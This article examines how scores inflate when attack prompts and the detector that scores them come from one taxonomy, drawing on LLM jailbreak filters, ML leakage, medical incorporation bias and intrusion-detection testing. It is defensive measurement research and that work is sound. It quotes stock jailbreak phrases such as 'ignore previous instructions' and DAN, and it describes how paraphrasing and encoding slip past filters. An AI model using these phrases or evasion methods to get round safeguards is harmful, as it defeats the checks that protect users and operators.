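# When attack prompts and the detector that scores them come from one taxonomy

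## How a test comes to share its source with the detector it grades

Red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find out where it fails. For a language model, the attacks are mostly prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to draw out an answer that the model's developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in the model's input, such as in an email or a web page, to make the model follow someone else's instructions. Many companies place a detector in front of their model, either a set of rules or a second model, to flag inputs as attacks. They test the detector by sending it attacks and counting how many it flags.

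In an invented example, a security team lists ten attack types, including role-play, encoded text and forged system messages. One engineer writes twenty prompts for each type, 200 in all. Another uses the same list to build a filter, with a handful of rules per type. The filter flags 190 of the 200 prompts, and the company advertises that it catches 95% of attacks. The count is correct, but every prompt belongs to a type that the filter's author had in hand while writing the rules, so the test doesn't measure how well the filter catches other types of attack. Writing more prompts from the list would not fix this. Going from 200 prompts to 2,000 would reduce the ordinary sampling error from about three percentage points either way to about one, but the result would still cover only the ten listed types.

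The list in this case is the source taxonomy, which means any rules, category list, templates or dataset from which the attacks, the detector or both come. A same-source test uses attacks taken from the source that also shaped the detector, while an independent-source test uses attacks made without that source. Inflation is the same-source score minus the score on the attacks that the claim is about, in percentage points. The company's claim is about the attacks its customers will face, so its inflation is 95 minus the percentage of those attacks that the filter would flag.

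### The parts of a test and the usual measures

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, lists four parts of a proper test specification: a taxonomy of attacks, a minimum number of prompts per category, a target spread of difficulty, and a rubric for what counts as a failure. In the invented case, the taxonomy is the ten-type list, the engineer chose twenty prompts per type, and nobody considered difficulty. The rubric is trivial because the filter's flag is itself the result. It is no longer trivial when the target is the language model, because someone has to decide whether the model's answer to a jailbreak was harmful. A judge usually decides this, and the judge is again a rule set or a model.

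The basic measure for a detector is its detection rate, the share of attacks that it flags, also called recall or the true-positive rate. A filter that flags everything scores 100% on this measure, so a test also needs harmless inputs. The share of those that the detector flags is the false-positive rate. If the company adds 1,000 ordinary customer prompts and the filter flags 30 of them, the false-positive rate is 3%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 190 out of 220, or 86%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, is 0.90. Accuracy, the share of all 1,200 inputs that the filter sorts correctly, is 97%.

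Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of attacks in the inputs. With 20,000 ordinary prompts and the same two rates, the filter raises 600 false alarms, and its precision falls to 24% and its F1 to 0.38, even though the filter is unchanged. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that detects 99% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate. If harmless inputs outnumber attacks a hundred to one, the system produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects.

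Many detectors give each input a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Arp and colleagues warn that such a curve can look excellent while precision is too low for practical use. All of these measures, including AUC, are calculated only from the attacks in the test, so they don't account for attacks that the testers left out.

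The usual measure of attacks on a language model is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as having worked. Stanford AIMS Lab defines the underlying quantity as the probability that a harmful request, drawn at random from a stated distribution and sent to the target, gets a response that meets a perfect criterion of failure. A same-source test replaces the distribution with the tester's own list and the criterion with a rubric taken from that list.

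Two attack success rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to a shared source. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities. One cause is a difference in the number of tries. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. According to the chapter, the same researchers sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, 50 times each to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes its answers more random. They counted a request as a success if any of its 50 tries worked, and reached a success rate of 0.83.

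### Four things that attacks and detector can share

Attack prompts and the detector can share categories, wording, a dataset or an author. A test may be independent of the detector in one of these respects but share a source with it in another, so any claim of independence needs to specify which respects it covers.

Two teams that write separately but work from one list of harm types still share its categories. The detector may well recognise each listed type in many phrasings, in which case its score on those types is accurate. But the test can't reveal failures on harm types that the list omits.

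Shared wording also makes scores less reliable for attacks on the list. A rule that matches the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will flag every test prompt that contains it, but the resulting score is poor evidence that the rule will catch "disregard what you were told earlier", which is the same attack. Templates cause the same problem on a larger scale. If forty prompts come from one template and differ only in the noun that fills the slot, the test counts one attack forty times.

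A shared dataset is harder to notice. Developers collect labelled prompts, train the detector on one part and test it on the rest. No prompt appears in both parts, but both have the same topics, typical lengths, formatting and labelling habits. The detector can learn to use any of these as a stand-in for "attack".

Finally, one person or one generating model may have written both the attacks that trained the detector and the attacks that test it, perhaps even from different category lists. The two sets then share habits of phrasing, and they share gaps, since any kind of attack that the writer or model never produces is missing from both. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls, including reliance on model-written training data and on model-made labels. Every paper had at least one of the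 nine, and the papers acknowledged only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

At the invented company, the test and the detector certainly share categories. If both engineers borrowed the sample phrases on the list, the test and the detector share wording too. Paraphrasing the 200 prompts would remove the shared wording but not the shared categories.

### Which way the error runs

A test that shares its source with a detector makes the detector look stronger than it is if the detector does worse on attacks its author did not think of, because the test leaves those attacks out. The detector probably does do worse on them, but a general-purpose model used as a detector may handle an attack outside the taxonomy about as well as one in it.

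The direction of the error is less certain for a judge. Suppose the company also writes its judge from the ten-type list, and the rubric for encoded text counts any answer in which the target model decodes the text. A model that decodes the message but declines the request is counted as broken, which pushes the attack success rate up. A model that decodes it and reveals a customer's address does harm that the rubric doesn't cover, which pushes the rate down. How far the two errors offset each other depends on how often each occurs.

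The taxonomy can also introduce an error before any response is judged. According to the Stanford chapter, Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests labelled as policy violations, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. When the attack and the rubric both come from that label, a helpful answer counts as a successful attack, and no disagreement between the two reveals the mistake.

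### How large the inflation can be

For a detector, a short calculation gives the size. Let *s* be the share of real attacks that resemble the source. Let *d_in* be the detection rate on attacks that resemble it, and *d_out* the rate on all others. The true detection rate *D* is the weighted average:

*D* = *s* · *d_in* + (1 − *s*) · *d_out*

The same-source score is *d_in*, since the test contains nothing else. Subtracting one from the other gives

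inflation = *d_in* − *D* = (1 − *s*)(*d_in* − *d_out*)

If the filter's 95% is *d_in*, 40% of real attacks look like something on the list, and the filter catches 30% of the rest, then *D* = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.56. The filter would therefore catch 56% of real attacks, 39 percentage points below the rate the company advertises.

Inflation is thus the share of real-world attacks the list leaves out, multiplied by how much worse the detector does on them. If either is zero, the same-source score is correct. The table keeps *d_in* at 0.95 and gives the inflation in percentage points as the other quantities vary.

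| Share of real attacks like the source (*s*) | *d_out* = 0.90 | *d_out* = 0.60 | *d_out* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 58.5 |

A detector that handles unfamiliar attacks well loses 4.5 points under a very narrow list, while a brittle one loses 6.5 points even under a list that covers 90% of attacks. Circular testing does the most harm to detectors that match the source closely, which also do very well on a same-source test.

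The formula relies on assumptions that real cases will not fully meet. It sorts attacks into two groups, although resemblance is a matter of degree. It also relies on the assumption that real attacks of a listed type are as easy to catch as the test prompts of that type. If the engineer wrote textbook examples, the true figure is even lower. Finally, it holds the mix of attacks fixed, but attackers who know the filter will shift towards whatever it misses, which lowers *s*.

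The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone knows *s*. Arp and colleagues note that researchers building security systems rarely know the true distribution of inputs exactly, and that sampling from it is sometimes impossible. An independent-source test doesn't measure *s* either, but it can estimate *d_out* if its attacks really are unlike the source. The gap between the two scores, *d_in* − *d_out*, is then the maximum inflation, reached only if no real attack resembles the source. For the invented filter, the maximum is 65 points.

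### Leakage between training and test data

Two older literatures describe the same fault. Machine learning researchers call it leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship doesn't exist in the setting the claim is about, so the model's performance looks better than it is. They list eight types of leakage, some as obvious as testing a model on its own training data. Same-source tests fit a subtler type, in which researchers don't draw the test set from the distribution of scientific interest. One of their examples is a study that used machine learning to predict autism but left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, even though the claim applied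 to those people too.

Whether such a gap counts as leakage depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan treat dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim is about a population with the same dependence. By that standard, a team can claim "Our filter catches 95% of prompts of these ten types, as our team writes them", but not "Our filter catches 95% of attacks".

Leakage is widespread. The journal version of the survey (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 the list on the project's Princeton University page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals cover only fields where someone had looked for leakage, so they do not give a rate for research as a whole. They also combine all eight types. Figures from computer security are more relevant here. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences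 and found that 90% had at least some sampling bias, meaning data that did not adequately represent the real problem, and 73% had used information in training that would not be available in practice.

Arp and colleagues also measured how much a convenient data source can inflate a detector's score. Researchers who build detectors for malicious Android apps often take harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets, because that is where each kind is easy to find. The team built one dataset from 10,000 harmless Google apps and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and another from the same harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones from Google's store. They trained and tested two published detection methods on each. When all the apps came from Google's store, the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for the first method and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the second.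 Accuracy hardly moved (from 99.4% to 98.0% for the first method), which is a good reason to distrust accuracy when attacks are rare. The address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to tell which store an app came from.

Because the team retrained on the second dataset, the two losses show how much the shortcut had helped. A detector trained on the first dataset and then used on malware from Google's store could lose more. The two losses are still useful to weigh against the invented 39 points.

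Outright copying also inflates scores. In a case study by Evertz and colleagues, including 20% of the test data in a model's fine-tuning, the extra training that fits it to a task, raised F1 by roughly 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. A developer can rule out that kind of overlap by searching for duplicates. The same search on the invented company's data would find none, because no test prompt appears in the filter.

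### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers judge a new diagnostic test against a reference standard, the best available way of telling who is ill. When the test is itself part of that standard, the result is incorporation bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study of how well X-rays and CT scans reveal a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeon's decision to operate, which was made after looking at the same scans. A case from traditional Chinese medicine is closer to a shared category list. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* warns that the syndrome definitions used as the reference included tongue signs, or did not clearly exclude them, so the reported accuracy may be too high by an unknown amount.

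American prosecutors have also relied on circular validation. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, examined three studies they cite as evidence that police officers can recognise drivers impaired by drugs. None of the studies used a reference that was independent of the evaluation it was meant to check.

The average effect of this bias seems modest, though the estimates are imprecise. Researchers compare studies with and without a flaw using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that an ill person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. Pavlou and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis in which studies with incorporation bias had odds ratios 1.4 times as high as others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8. For a test that is right 80% of the time in both the ill and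 the healthy, a factor of 1.4 would raise both figures to about 83%, and a factor of 2.8 would raise them to 87%. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* (Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues, 2024) found a factor of 1.22 (0.62 to 2.41) for studies with any sort of doubt about the reference standard, which is also compatible with no effect.

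The evidence for a different flaw is much clearer. In a 1999 review that Pavlou and colleagues also cite, studies that recruited the plainly ill and the plainly healthy as separate groups had odds ratios three times as high as studies without this flaw, with an interval of 2.0 to 4.5, well above 1. A same-source attack set has this flaw in addition to any circular scoring, because its attacks are clear examples of known types.

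How much a shared source biases a result depends on whether the test and the reference make the same mistakes. Pavlou and colleagues explain that an imperfect reference inflates a test's apparent accuracy if their errors are correlated and lowers it if their errors are independent. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated the comparison of two tests against one imperfect reference. The bias in the difference between the tests' detection or false-positive rates was fairly small in realistic settings. It became strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. A vendor creates similar conditions by comparing its filter with a rival's on attacks written from the vendor's own list, which suggests that a shared source biases rankings at least as much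 as single scores.

The medical case most like a shared taxonomy comes from dentistry. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image the system saw, or the authors could not establish an independent one. The system's output never entered the reference, so this is not incorporation bias in the strict sense, but the human and the system look at the same image, and both miss any lesion it does not show. In the same way, the filter and the test both miss any attack type that is not on the company's list.

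One commercial product family was tested both ways. It detected 92.3% of lesions when the reference was two readers of the same X-rays, but 47.9% when the reference was three-dimensional scans that specialists read without seeing the X-rays. The 44-point difference illustrates the effect of the reference more than it measures it, because the two studies covered different patients and different numbers of teeth (60 in the first and 339 in the second).

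To show what a same-image score might miss, Alkhattab and Bokhary work through a scenario that is equivalent to the inflation formula. If the human reader sees 27% of the disease, and the system flags 90% of what the reader sees but flags the rest no more often than it flags healthy teeth (2%), then the system finds 0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.02, or about 26%, of the disease. Here *d_out* is the false-positive rate. Anyone assessing a detector can make the same pessimistic assumption. The invented filter flags 3% of harmless prompts. If it flagged unlisted attacks no more often than that, and 40% of real attacks were of listed types, it would catch 40% of all attacks, and the inflation would be 55 points. The filter could do even worse, because an attacker can write prompts that look more innocent than the average customer's.

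### What a same-source test is good for

A same-source test is still useful. Alkhattab and Bokhary hold that a reading of the same image is an adequate reference for a system that claims only to find what a reader would find in that image, as long as its makers report the result as agreement. Similarly, a same-source test can check whether a detector's rules work as intended. If the list contains encoded text and the filter lets encoded text through, a rule is broken or missing, and prompts written from the list are the quickest way to find out. Each of the ten prompts that the invented filter missed gives its author a place to start looking for the fault. Running the same 200 prompts after every change to the rules will also show whether a fix has broken something else.

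A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. If a detector does at least as well on familiar attacks as on strange ones, its same-source score is an upper limit on its detection rate in use. A filter that catches 60% of the attacks written from its own rulebook can therefore be judged weak without further testing. With the 95% score in the example, the detection rate in use could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%, even if two in five attacks are of listed types and the filter flags the rest at least as often as it flags harmless prompts.

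## Network attacks generated from one product's own signatures

The earliest clear measurement of how a shared source affects a test comes from network security in 2003. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic, or activity on one computer, and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Most commercial systems at the time worked by checking packets of data against signatures, which are written descriptions of known attacks.

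Signatures can also be used to generate attacks. In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer generated packets from the signatures of Snort, a free system whose signatures are public. They sent the packets to Snort and to Net Prowler, a commercial Symantec product with its own signatures.

### How a signature becomes a packet

One signature in the paper describes a packet that arrives from port 60000, goes to port 2140 of a particular machine, and has "/bin/sh" in its first 20 bytes. Snort raises an alert if a packet meets all these conditions. The researchers' tool, Mucus, uses the signature to create a matching packet. If the signature allows a range of values for a field, Mucus picks one at random, and if it sets no condition, Mucus picks any legal value. It then copies the required text into the body of the packet, pads the rest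 with random bits and sends it. The packet meets every condition in the signature but can't harm anything, because it contains no working attack.

Earlier tools of this kind had a hostile purpose, which was to flood a detector with such packets so that its operators would overlook the real attack among the false alarms. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) built a tool that reproduced almost all of Snort's signatures, but they tried it only on Snort. In *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, Mell, Hu and colleagues (2003) report that the NSS Group, a testing company, aimed two other tools, Stick and Snot, at a range of mostly commercial products in 2001, and that most of the products did not respond.

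Mutz and colleagues first considered using Snot. When they gave it the signatures of a newer Snort release, it triggered the correct alert for only 528 of 1,212 (43.6%). The score was low because Snot could not translate the newer signatures, so they wrote Mucus instead.

### Two products, the same 949 packets

The main experiment used 949 Snort signatures, with one packet for each. Most packets used TCP, a protocol in which two machines open a session before exchanging data. The others used UDP, which needs no session, or ICMP, which carries control messages such as pings. The Snort figures hold across 100 runs with fresh random values, and the Net Prowler figures are averages over ten runs.

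| Protocol | Packets per run | Snort, correct alerts | Net Prowler, alerts of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 739 | 739 (100%) | 34.0 (4.6%) |
| UDP | 130 | 130 (100%) | 59.3 (45.6%) |
| ICMP | 80 | 80 (100%) | 8.2 (10.2%) |
| All | 949 | 949 (100%) | 101.5 (10.7%) |

The researchers partly determined Snort's perfect score in advance by leaving out signatures for which Snort did not consistently raise the matching alert. The Snort release had 1,243 signatures, of which Mucus could translate 1,055. The researchers excluded 106 of those and kept the other 949. Counting the 106 as failures would lower the score to 90%.

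The 106 were also the most informative part of the exercise. Two of Snort's signatures for a remote-control program called DeepThroat differ only in the text they match, "88" in one and "13" in the other. When the random padding of an "88" packet happened to contain "13", Snort reported the wrong signature and stopped checking. Mutz and colleagues used this behavior in an attack. They took a working exploit that gives an intruder full control of a machine, added a short string from a low-priority signature, and sent it from the port specified in that signature. With the rules in one order, Snort reported only the minor event.

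Snort's score also depends on one setting. With session tracking switched on, Snort ignores TCP packets that belong to no open session, and Mucus never opened one. Snort therefore ignored all 739 TCP packets, leaving 210 correct alerts out of 949, or 22%. Yet session tracking makes Snort a better detector, since a TCP packet outside a session is not a real attack. *Experiences Benchmarking Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ranum, 2001) describes a test with the same flaw, in which the tester replayed only the attacker's half of some recorded sessions. Many products raised alerts. The product from NFR Security, where Ranum was chief technology officer, raised none because it tracked sessions, so it looked worse than less rigorous products.

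Net Prowler's 10.7% score is not a detection rate, because the packets were harmless and every alert on them was a false alarm. A more discerning product would have scored lower. Net Prowler's signatures may also cover different attacks from Snort's. The score also depends on the mix of protocols in Snort's list, because 78% of the packets used TCP, the protocol Net Prowler responded to least. Giving the three protocols equal weight would raise its score to 20%.

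The two columns count different things. The researchers had no access to Net Prowler's signatures and could not check whether its alerts were correct, so they counted all of them. Some were plainly wrong, such as an alert about an unusual routing option on a packet that imitated a suspicious web request. Net Prowler's score would be even lower by the standard applied to Snort.

Mutz and colleagues warn against using Mucus to measure a system's false positive or false negative rate. The 89-point gap is between two detectors on one set of attacks, so it does not measure inflation, which would require testing one detector on two sets. It does show how far a shared source can skew a comparison between products.

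### Seven real attacks, chosen from Snort's list

To find out why Net Prowler had raised no alerts, the team collected seven real attacks from the internet and ran each one alongside its Mucus imitation. Snort raised alerts for all seven real attacks and all seven imitations. Net Prowler detected two real attacks and one imitation.

Net Prowler had therefore ignored six imitations. It caught the real version of one, an attack on a web script called phf, so it was right to ignore that imitation. It missed the real versions of the other five. Mutz and colleagues took this as evidence that Net Prowler's signature set was smaller than Snort's or largely different from it.

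Using real attacks removes the problem of harmless packets, but the choice of attacks still depended on Snort's rules. The team had picked attacks for which Snort had a rule, because Mucus needed a rule to produce the imitation. Snort could have failed only if one of its rules did not match the attack it was written for. Nobody tested Snort on seven attacks picked from Net Prowler's list. The sample is also so small that, even if the seven attacks had been drawn at random from those Snort covers, two out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

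The same difficulty affects any test of signature-based products. Mell and colleagues point out that the result largely reflects which attacks the testers included, and that their choice may arbitrarily favour one product. Zanero (2006), in *My IDS is better than yours! or... is it ?*, asks whether such a test measures the detection engine or the rule set, and whether a missing rule should count as a miss. For someone choosing a product to use with its default rules, it probably should, since the attack gets through either way. But then the testers need a list of attacks compiled independently of all the products.

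Vendors can also fit a detector to the test. Ranum describes a vendor at a conference contest who knew that the test included attacks on NFS, a file-sharing protocol, but no ordinary NFS traffic. The vendor reprogrammed its product on the spot to raise an alert at any NFS traffic, and the product received high marks for detection.

### Cross-testing

Mutz and colleagues meant the Snort experiment as the start of a larger design they called cross-testing. For each of *n* detection systems, a generator turns the system's signatures into a set of attacks, and the other systems then run on that set. If each system also runs on its own set, the result is a square table of *n*² scores, in which *d_ij* is the share of attacks made from system *i*'s signatures that system *j* flags. Adding a product requires only a new parser for its signature language, because all the products can share one packet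 generator.

The scores on the diagonal, where *i* = *j*, show whether the generator and the detection engine work as intended. The scores off the diagonal show how much of one vendor's list another vendor's product covers. An average over both would reward each product for recognising its own list. With two products, half of each average would come from that source. The 2003 experiment filled one row:

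| Attacks made from | Snort | Net Prowler |
|---|---|---|
| Snort's signatures | 100% | 10.7% |
| Net Prowler's signatures | not measured | not measured |

A hypothetical example shows why the second row matters. Suppose product A has signatures for 1,000 attacks and product B has signatures for 100 of the same attacks. B flags 10% of A's attacks, and A flags all of B's. Now suppose B also has signatures for 1,000 attacks, but shares only 100 of them with A. B still flags 10% of A's attacks, but A now flags only 10% of B's. A covers more attacks than B in the first case and the same number in the second. Net Prowler's 10.7% fits both cases, and only Snort's score on attacks made from Net Prowler's signatures could show which case applies.

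The second row would also help to estimate inflation. A product's diagonal score minus its score on another vendor's attacks approximates *d_in* − *d_out*, the maximum inflation, if the other vendor's list really is different. Snort lacks an off-diagonal score and Net Prowler lacks a diagonal one, so the experiment doesn't provide this estimate for either product. A complete table would still omit attacks that no vendor had listed.

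Cross-testing stalled because vendors would not share their signatures. The team asked Enterasys, NFR and Symantec for copies under a non-disclosure agreement, by email and in person, but all three refused. According to Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004), in *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, developers of closed products believed that secrecy protected them from evasion, floods of false alarms and theft of their intellectual property. Three years later, Massicotte (2007), in *Intrusion Detection System (IDS) Testing with a Packet Stimulator System*, found that Snort was still the only system with a large enough open rule set, and that work on Snot, Stick and Mucus seemed to have stopped. Massicotte built a new generator and used it only to check Snort's engine and configuration against Snort's own rules, a legitimate use of a same-source test.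 The test found rules that could not fire under the default settings because they matched doubled slashes, which Snort removed before applying the rules.

### GENESIDS and the return to the diagonal

In *How to Test an IDS?* (2018), Erlacher and Dressler proposed using traffic generated from Snort rules to measure attack coverage, meaning how many possible attacks a system can detect. Their generator, GENESIDS, took 8,101 rules for attacks carried in web requests and sent one request per rule within a proper TCP session. They then ran Snort on the recorded traffic with the same 8,101 rules loaded. Over 100 repetitions, an average of more than 97% of the requests triggered the right alert.

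Erlacher and Dressler present this figure as evidence that GENESIDS works, and the design is sound for that purpose. They assume, as they state, that every rule written for Snort should trigger its alert in Snort. That assumption makes the figure useless as a measure of Snort's coverage. The failures don't measure coverage either. The researchers examined all 363 rules that had failed at least once and traced most of the failures to how GENESIDS builds requests. For example, it joins several pieces of text into one long web address, which breaks rules that require an exact match, and it sometimes picks random characters that a web request can't contain.

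For a demonstration the same year, Erlacher and Dressler (2018, *Testing IDS using GENESIDS*) planned to mix 1,000 attacks generated from 1,000 Snort rules into harmless traffic and count how many Snort detected. They put "evaluate" in quotation marks when describing the plan. The earlier run suggests that Snort would detect about 97% of these attacks if it had the rules loaded and kept up with the traffic, regardless of what share of real attacks it misses.

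They acknowledge that Snort's rules leave out rare and unknown attacks, and suggest that users write extra rules for them. But if Snort also loads the extra rules, it will catch those attacks too. Testing a different detector with the same traffic would be more informative and would fill one of the off-diagonal cells that Mutz and colleagues wanted.

### Real exploits in altered form

Vigna and colleagues tested closed products without access to their signatures. They started from ten public exploits (working programs that take advantage of a particular flaw) and automatically generated variants of each. Some changes split the attack across several packets, while others encoded it differently or inserted characters that the target ignores. The team ran each variant against a vulnerable machine and discarded those that no longer worked, so any variant a product missed was a real attack.

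Snort and a leading commercial product, RealSecure, each detected all ten exploits in their original form. Variants of six exploits got past Snort, and variants of nine got past RealSecure. Since both products had detected the originals, these failures come from changes in form rather than a missing category. The experiment therefore deals with shared wording rather than shared categories, which are the main concern of cross-testing.

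For each exploit, the engine could produce between about a hundred and several hundred thousand variants, and the team stopped as soon as one got through. A product that caught nearly every variant would still count as evaded, so the scores are not detection rates. Vigna and colleagues caution against ranking the two products on these results, and Zanero adds that the choice of exploits and alterations could bias such a ranking.

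Some of the successful changes were trivial. One Snort signature looked for an overlong text in a command to a mail server. The command gives the length of the text as a number, and Snort read only the first few characters of that number, so writing 1024 as 000000001024 hid the attack.

Another group of testers had used many of the same techniques by hand on similar versions of both products and judged them quite resistant to evasion. One variant suggests how both results could be true. Since 2000, a public tool called SideStep had hidden attacks on file servers by inserting a particular control sequence into the commands. Both products correctly removed that sequence, but other control sequences got past them.

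## Two rule-based detectors tested on wording taken from their own rules

Rules that match the text of a prompt have the same weakness as the signatures in Snort and RealSecure, and an attacker can reword an English sentence in far more ways than a file-server command. In each of two single-author projects from 2026, the author tested a detector on material that suited it and then on other material, which gives some idea of how much a detector's score can depend on wording.

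### From probe to finding to rule

*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes software that turns successful attacks into detection rules. A security team sends a fixed set of scripted attacks, called probes, to its own application. Each probe that succeeds produces a record called a finding, and the software converts the finding into a rule for the team's SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and raises alerts.

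A category from OWASP's Top 10 lists links each probe to a rule. OWASP is a community body that ranks the main security risks for web applications and for applications built on language models. For example, one probe contains the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreak, which tells the model to play a character without restrictions. The probe is labeled LLM01, the 2025 list's code for prompt injection, which Maiorano treats as including jailbreaks. If the attack works, the finding gets the same label. The software looks up LLM01 in a library of 23 templates and copies the template's detection block, which lists the text to match, into a new rule. It also adds a reference to the finding so an analyst can trace an alert back to the probe.

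The rules and the probes overlap heavily, although the software does not copy any of the probe's text into the rule. Maiorano argues that not copying the text separates the two. The LLM01 template and probes both come from a small stock of famous jailbreaks. The template matches "ignore previous instructions", "DAN mode", "developer mode", "grandmother" and a formatting marker that opens a new turn in a chat. The six probes include the DAN prompt, a developer-mode prompt, an emotional appeal involving a grandmother and a message that forges the same marker.

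The lookup also guarantees one of the study's results. The language-model set has 17 probes in five categories. In the main run, eight probes got past the target, a deliberately vulnerable chatbot, and all eight produced a rule. Every category with a probe has a template, so a successful probe could fail to produce a rule only if the code had a bug.

Templates for categories without probes went untested, and at least two of them seem to have the wrong number. The library lists training-data poisoning as LLM03 and overloading the model as LLM04. According to *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026), those codes stand for supply-chain risks and data poisoning, respectively, in the 2025 list. OWASP (2026) changed the numbers again in the edition it published in August. The sixth entry is now unbounded consumption, which covers requests that run up costs, according to SC Media's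 *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Maiorano's LLM06 template is for excessive agency, meaning a model with too much power to act, so a new cost-attack probe with the 2026 number would be scored with the wrong rule.

### Seven of seven, then none of fifty

For the first check, Maiorano took each rule's first keyword, built a log line containing it, and ran the rule on that line. All seven language-model rules that the test program could evaluate raised an alert. Only a fault in the program could have lowered the score. Maiorano calls the result self-referential and uses it only to confirm that the program works. At least two of the seven rules must be copies, because the five categories supply only five detection blocks.

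The next test ran the LLM01 rules on 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that the template's author had not seen. The rules flagged none of them, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 7%.

The 100% is the share of rules that match their own keywords, and the 0% is the share of prompts that at least one rule flags, so the difference between them is not a fall in a single measure. The first test contained no attacks, so its score is not a detection rate and can't be used to calculate inflation.

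The test also changed what the rules had to detect. AdvBench prompts ask openly for harmful content, such as a guide to identity theft or a piece of malware. Maiorano's rules match the jailbreak phrases that an attacker might wrap around such a request, so failing to flag a plain request for malware doesn't count as missing a jailbreak. The 0 out of 50 result shows that the rules don't detect harmful prompts in general, but it is little evidence about whether they detect jailbreaks.

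Maiorano's companion paper, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, allows a fairer comparison. It puts a similar filter, which has eight patterns for well-known attack phrases, in front of a dummy chatbot with no other defences. The six LLM01 probes produced 12 findings without the filter and none with it. Maiorano also tried the filter on a wider set of 60 attack templates, 20 of them in LLM01. It blocked 4 of the 20 LLM01 templates (20%, 95% confidence interval 8% to 42%). Both sets belong to the same category, so this fall of about 80 points comes mostly from unfamiliar wording and techniques. The samples are tiny and the filter differs from the Sigma study's rules, but a change of target can't explain the result.

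Rewording the 20 templates lowered the rate further. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each, and the filter blocked 5 of the 100. Gemini was told to keep the intent of the attack but avoid the original's trigger words, which are what the filter matches. The 100 paraphrases are also weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks because they come from only 20 templates.

The scoring in this experiment may also be circular. Maiorano repeated the test with the real Gemini model behind the same filter and got identical block rates, which suggested that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. But the scoring program counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained "cannot help with that", the filter's stock wording, or if the server returned an error code. If Gemini refused in different words, the program counted the attack as unblocked. An earlier version had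 matched "I'm sorry", but one of the dummy chatbots used that phrase in its ordinary replies, so Maiorano narrowed the check.

### A rewrite guided by the failures

After the zero on AdvBench, Maiorano rewrote the LLM01 template. The new version keeps the jailbreak phrases and adds 19 terms for harmful subjects, including "identity theft", "phishing", "malware" and "fraud". It also has two patterns that pair a verb such as "write" or "create" with an object such as "malware" or "bomb".

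| LLM01 rules | AdvBench prompts flagged | Confusable harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in a test program | 0 of 50 | not measured |
| Rewritten, as a prototype | 31 of 50 | 4 of 26 |
| Rewritten, from the finished software | 30 of 50 | not measured separately |
| Rewritten, in a live system | 15 of 50 | 2 of 26 |

The last drop in detections has nothing to do with the prompts and rules sharing a source. For the live test, Maiorano kept the same 50 prompts but loaded the rules into OpenSearch, a search engine that can serve as a SIEM. OpenSearch rejected the symbol that the rules use for the edge of a word, so Maiorano removed it. Matching also became case-sensitive, unlike in the test program. Maiorano attributes the loss of half the detections to these changes.

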